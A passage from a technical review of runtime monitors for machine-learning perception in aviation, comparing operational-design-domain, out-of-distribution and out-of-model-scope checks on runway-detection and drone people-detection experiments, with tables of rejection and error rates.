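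The OOD monitor rejected 19% of the normal images, although cut-offs at 1% on each side of four properties should reject at most 8% of images from the training distribution. The 22 training runways may cover too narrow a range of terrain and light to represent 79 others.

### Results on corrupted pictures

For the second test, Dario and colleagues corrupted the same images with methods from the ImageNet-C benchmark. They used five kinds of corruption at three levels each. The ODD monitor could not respond to these changes because the recorded position and attitude stayed the same. The table shows some of the OOD monitor's results:

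| Corruption | Network's error rate | SG | RH | AC | Share of images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, mild | 31.9% | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 99.8% |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 81.6% | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 100% |
| Fog, light | 24.2% | 0.089 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 40% |
| Fog, heavy | 29.3% | 0.281 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 95% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 0.060 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 19% |

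The OOD monitor reduced the residual hazard to zero in 6 of the 15 settings, but in each of those it rejected at least 99.8% of the images. Switching off the network would also have reduced the hazard to zero. With mild noise, the monitor discarded correct answers on 68% of the images. The zero-hazard results therefore show that the monitor can detect noise, but they don't show whether it can tell errors from correct answers.

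Dario and colleagues consider this many rejections acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. This is reasonable for noise, because a landing aid that is wrong on a third of its pictures should probably be off until the camera recovers, and if few flights are affected, little is lost overall.

The monitor's misses are harder to justify. Medium frosted blur almost doubled the network's error rate, yet the monitor rejected about the same share of images as it did without corruption. The network was wrong on 31% of the rejected images, compared with 39% of all the blurred images. In light fog, too, the error rate was slightly higher among the accepted images than among all the foggy images. Both corruptions evidently caused errors without changing the four image properties enough for the monitor to reject the images.

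The OMS monitor performed badly on noise. Under strong noise, it rejected 46% of the correct answers but only 6% of the wrong ones. One likely reason is that it checks the features of the boxes the network draws. If noise makes the network miss the runway, there is no box to check, and the monitor accepts the image.

Dario and colleagues recommend using the OOD monitor first to remove clearly abnormal images, then the OMS monitor for finer decisions on the rest. They also conclude that the monitors reject too many correct answers to be used in safety-critical systems.

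### Changing the ODD without changing the network

An ODD is a design decision, so engineers can move its boundary without changing any pictures. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) did this for the same landing task because the original ranges allowed some unrealistic positions. It reduced the sideways limit from 4° to 3° and widened the vertical range to between 1.8° and 5.2°. A picture taken 3.5° to the side is now outside the ODD, and one taken on a 4.5° descent is now inside it. A network trained on the original images would still give the same answers for both pictures.

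They also extended the ODD to airports with several runways. The first version of the dataset covered only single-runway airports, although airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

Bougacha and colleagues generate images of the same aircraft position with several flight simulators and satellite-image services. Because these sources place the runway a few metres apart, an aircraft near the ODD boundary can be inside the ODD in one image and outside it in another. They label a band around the ODD as "Extended ODD" to identify these borderline cases.

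An ODD can also describe the image itself. Cappi and colleagues began with "the infinite set of all images" that a camera could record during a landing, which they called unusable. They suggested translating operating conditions into image properties, for instance by turning the permitted weather into ranges of brightness and contrast. Checking an image's brightness against such a range is ODD monitoring. The same check is OOD monitoring if the limits come from the training images instead.

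### A monitor tested in flight

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of limit on the same four image properties in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. Their OOD check inspired the one in the runway experiment. At the German Aerospace Center, they flew a drone as a stand-in for an air taxi and used a network to detect people on the landing site.

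The aircraft's operational domain and the network's ODD had different limits:

| Parameter | Whole aircraft | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m |
| Speed | up to 15 m/s | up to 10 m/s |
| Camera angle | up to 45° either way | up to 10° either way |

The researchers chose the network's limits from the available training data and their engineering judgement. They then made 12 flights, all but the first over mannequins. They deliberately made some flights outside these limits, such as at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45°.

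On 587 labelled images, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. On the images inside the ODD, these figures rose to 87% and 96%. The improvement was much larger than in the runway experiment, probably because some flights went far beyond the limits and the limits followed the training data closely. At 80 metres, a person appears half as tall as at 40 metres. The comparison does not show how many correct detections the ODD check would discard.

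On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape over the lens blurred the picture. The altitude, speed and camera angle were all inside the ODD, so checking them could not detect the problem. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed either. But the edge measure was at most 0.01 on the blurred images and at least 0.1 on the others, so a threshold between these values would separate the two groups perfectly. The test covered only one kind of blur over one airfield, and a different scene might have fewer edges even through a clean lens.

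The monitor was not connected to the autopilot, so the flights tested detection but not an automatic response. Torens, Gupta and colleagues automate an earlier step in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, with software that converts each limit in a written ODD into a rule that raises an alarm when the aircraft crosses it.

### Learning the ODD from data

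Engineers can also derive the ODD from recorded operating conditions, which is useful when they cannot write down how all the parameters interact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give every recorded condition a bell-shaped influence on its surroundings. If α_i(x) is the influence of recording i on a new condition x, between 0 and 1, the combined score is

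$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

For example, two recordings with influences of 0.5 and 0.4 give a score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold set using recordings held back for that purpose.

The method was tested on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose ODDs were already known. The threshold was set to exclude at most 10% of future conditions from the same source as the recordings. More than 99% of the conditions the method accepted were inside the known ODD, but it accepted only 59% of the test conditions inside the known ODD for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. Most of the conditions it rejected inside the known ODD were in areas the recordings did not cover.

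The boundary produced by Christensen and colleagues' method follows the data more closely than a convex hull does. In one test, they excluded a region from the ODD and checked points inside it. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of these points, while their method accepted 4%. Adding recorded examples from the excluded region reduced their method's rate to about 0.6%.

The method finds conditions that are common in the data, which are not necessarily safe. Christensen and colleagues note that the ODD will include unsafe conditions that appear in the recordings and exclude valid ones that do not. If engineers use the training data as the recordings, the ODD becomes another description of the training distribution, so they can no longer use it to discover that the training data are incomplete.

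In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two by giving the network a separate ODD from the larger component that contains it. In their take-off example, the component must work from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The network's ODD starts at sea level because there is too little data from lower altitudes to train it. Below sea level, the component has to work without the network's output.

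They also allow for a written ODD that turns out to be wrong. The take-off component's ODD has a speed limit of Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound), but heavy cargo aircraft may take off faster. If the component is meant for these aircraft, the engineers have to extend its ODD.

Data errors can also put an input on the wrong side of the boundary. Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs "inliers". In their example, a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000 feet, so an aircraft far outside the take-off range appears to be inside it. A check on the faulty value accepts the input, so comparing the value with an independent sensor's reading may be the only way to catch the error.

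### A second meaning of "out-of-model-scope"

So far, "out-of-model-scope" has described an input that the network gets wrong. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, instead use the term when the network's internal features do not contain the information needed for the task, whether or not its answer is correct.

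The runway detector is a network that predicts where the four corners of a runway appear in a picture. Its internal features are broken down into 512 recurring patterns, called atoms. The training pictures came from four sources. An atom that is active at a similar rate in all four counts as "content", such as a runway edge, and an atom that is active mainly in one or two counts as "style", such as the colours of a particular simulator. The division is at the median, so half the atoms fall into each group.

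They then trained a simple classifier to detect whether enough relevant atoms are active. It used only 34 atoms and reached an AUROC of 0.96 in separating pictures of runways from crops with all four runway corners outside the frame. Content atoms made up 78% of the chosen atoms, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The result shows that the network's features indicate whether a runway is present. It doesn't show that the classifier can find errors, because a network can misplace the corners even when the runway is plainly visible. Valentin and colleagues warn that corner errors of more than two pixels can shift the estimated aircraft position by hundreds of metres. Half of their ordinary test pictures had an average error above 1.9 pixels. Many pictures could therefore be inside the model scope by Valentin and colleagues' definition but outside it by the error-based one.

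Conversely, a network that finds no runway features may still predict the corners correctly by chance. That would be a success under one definition and out of scope under the other.

Valentin and colleagues also use "OOD" in a way that conflicts with the proposal of Dario and colleagues. They apply it to methods that check a network's outputs, for instance by comparing the answers of several networks. Those methods would be OMS monitors under the proposal.

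### Inputs on different sides of the boundaries

The table applies the error-based definition of model scope to a network trained on pictures from the original approach ranges. For the ODD, it uses the narrower 3° sideways limit from *LARD 2.0* and the requirement for clear weather. The last column lists the monitor from the runway experiment that would be most likely to reject each picture.

| Picture | Inside the ODD | Like the training data | Network right | Most suitable monitor |
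|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary daylight approach, with the predicted box too low | yes | yes | no | OMS |
| Ordinary approach with mild camera noise, runway found | yes | no | yes | OOD |
| Clear approach with an unfamiliar road that the network also marks as a runway | yes | no | no | OMS, if the road's features are unusual |
| Clear approach from 3.5° to the side, runway found | no | yes | yes | ODD |
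| Clear approach from 3.5° to the side, with the predicted box too low | no | yes | no | ODD |
| Approach in heavy fog, runway found | no | no | yes | OOD, because the ODD monitor has no weather data |
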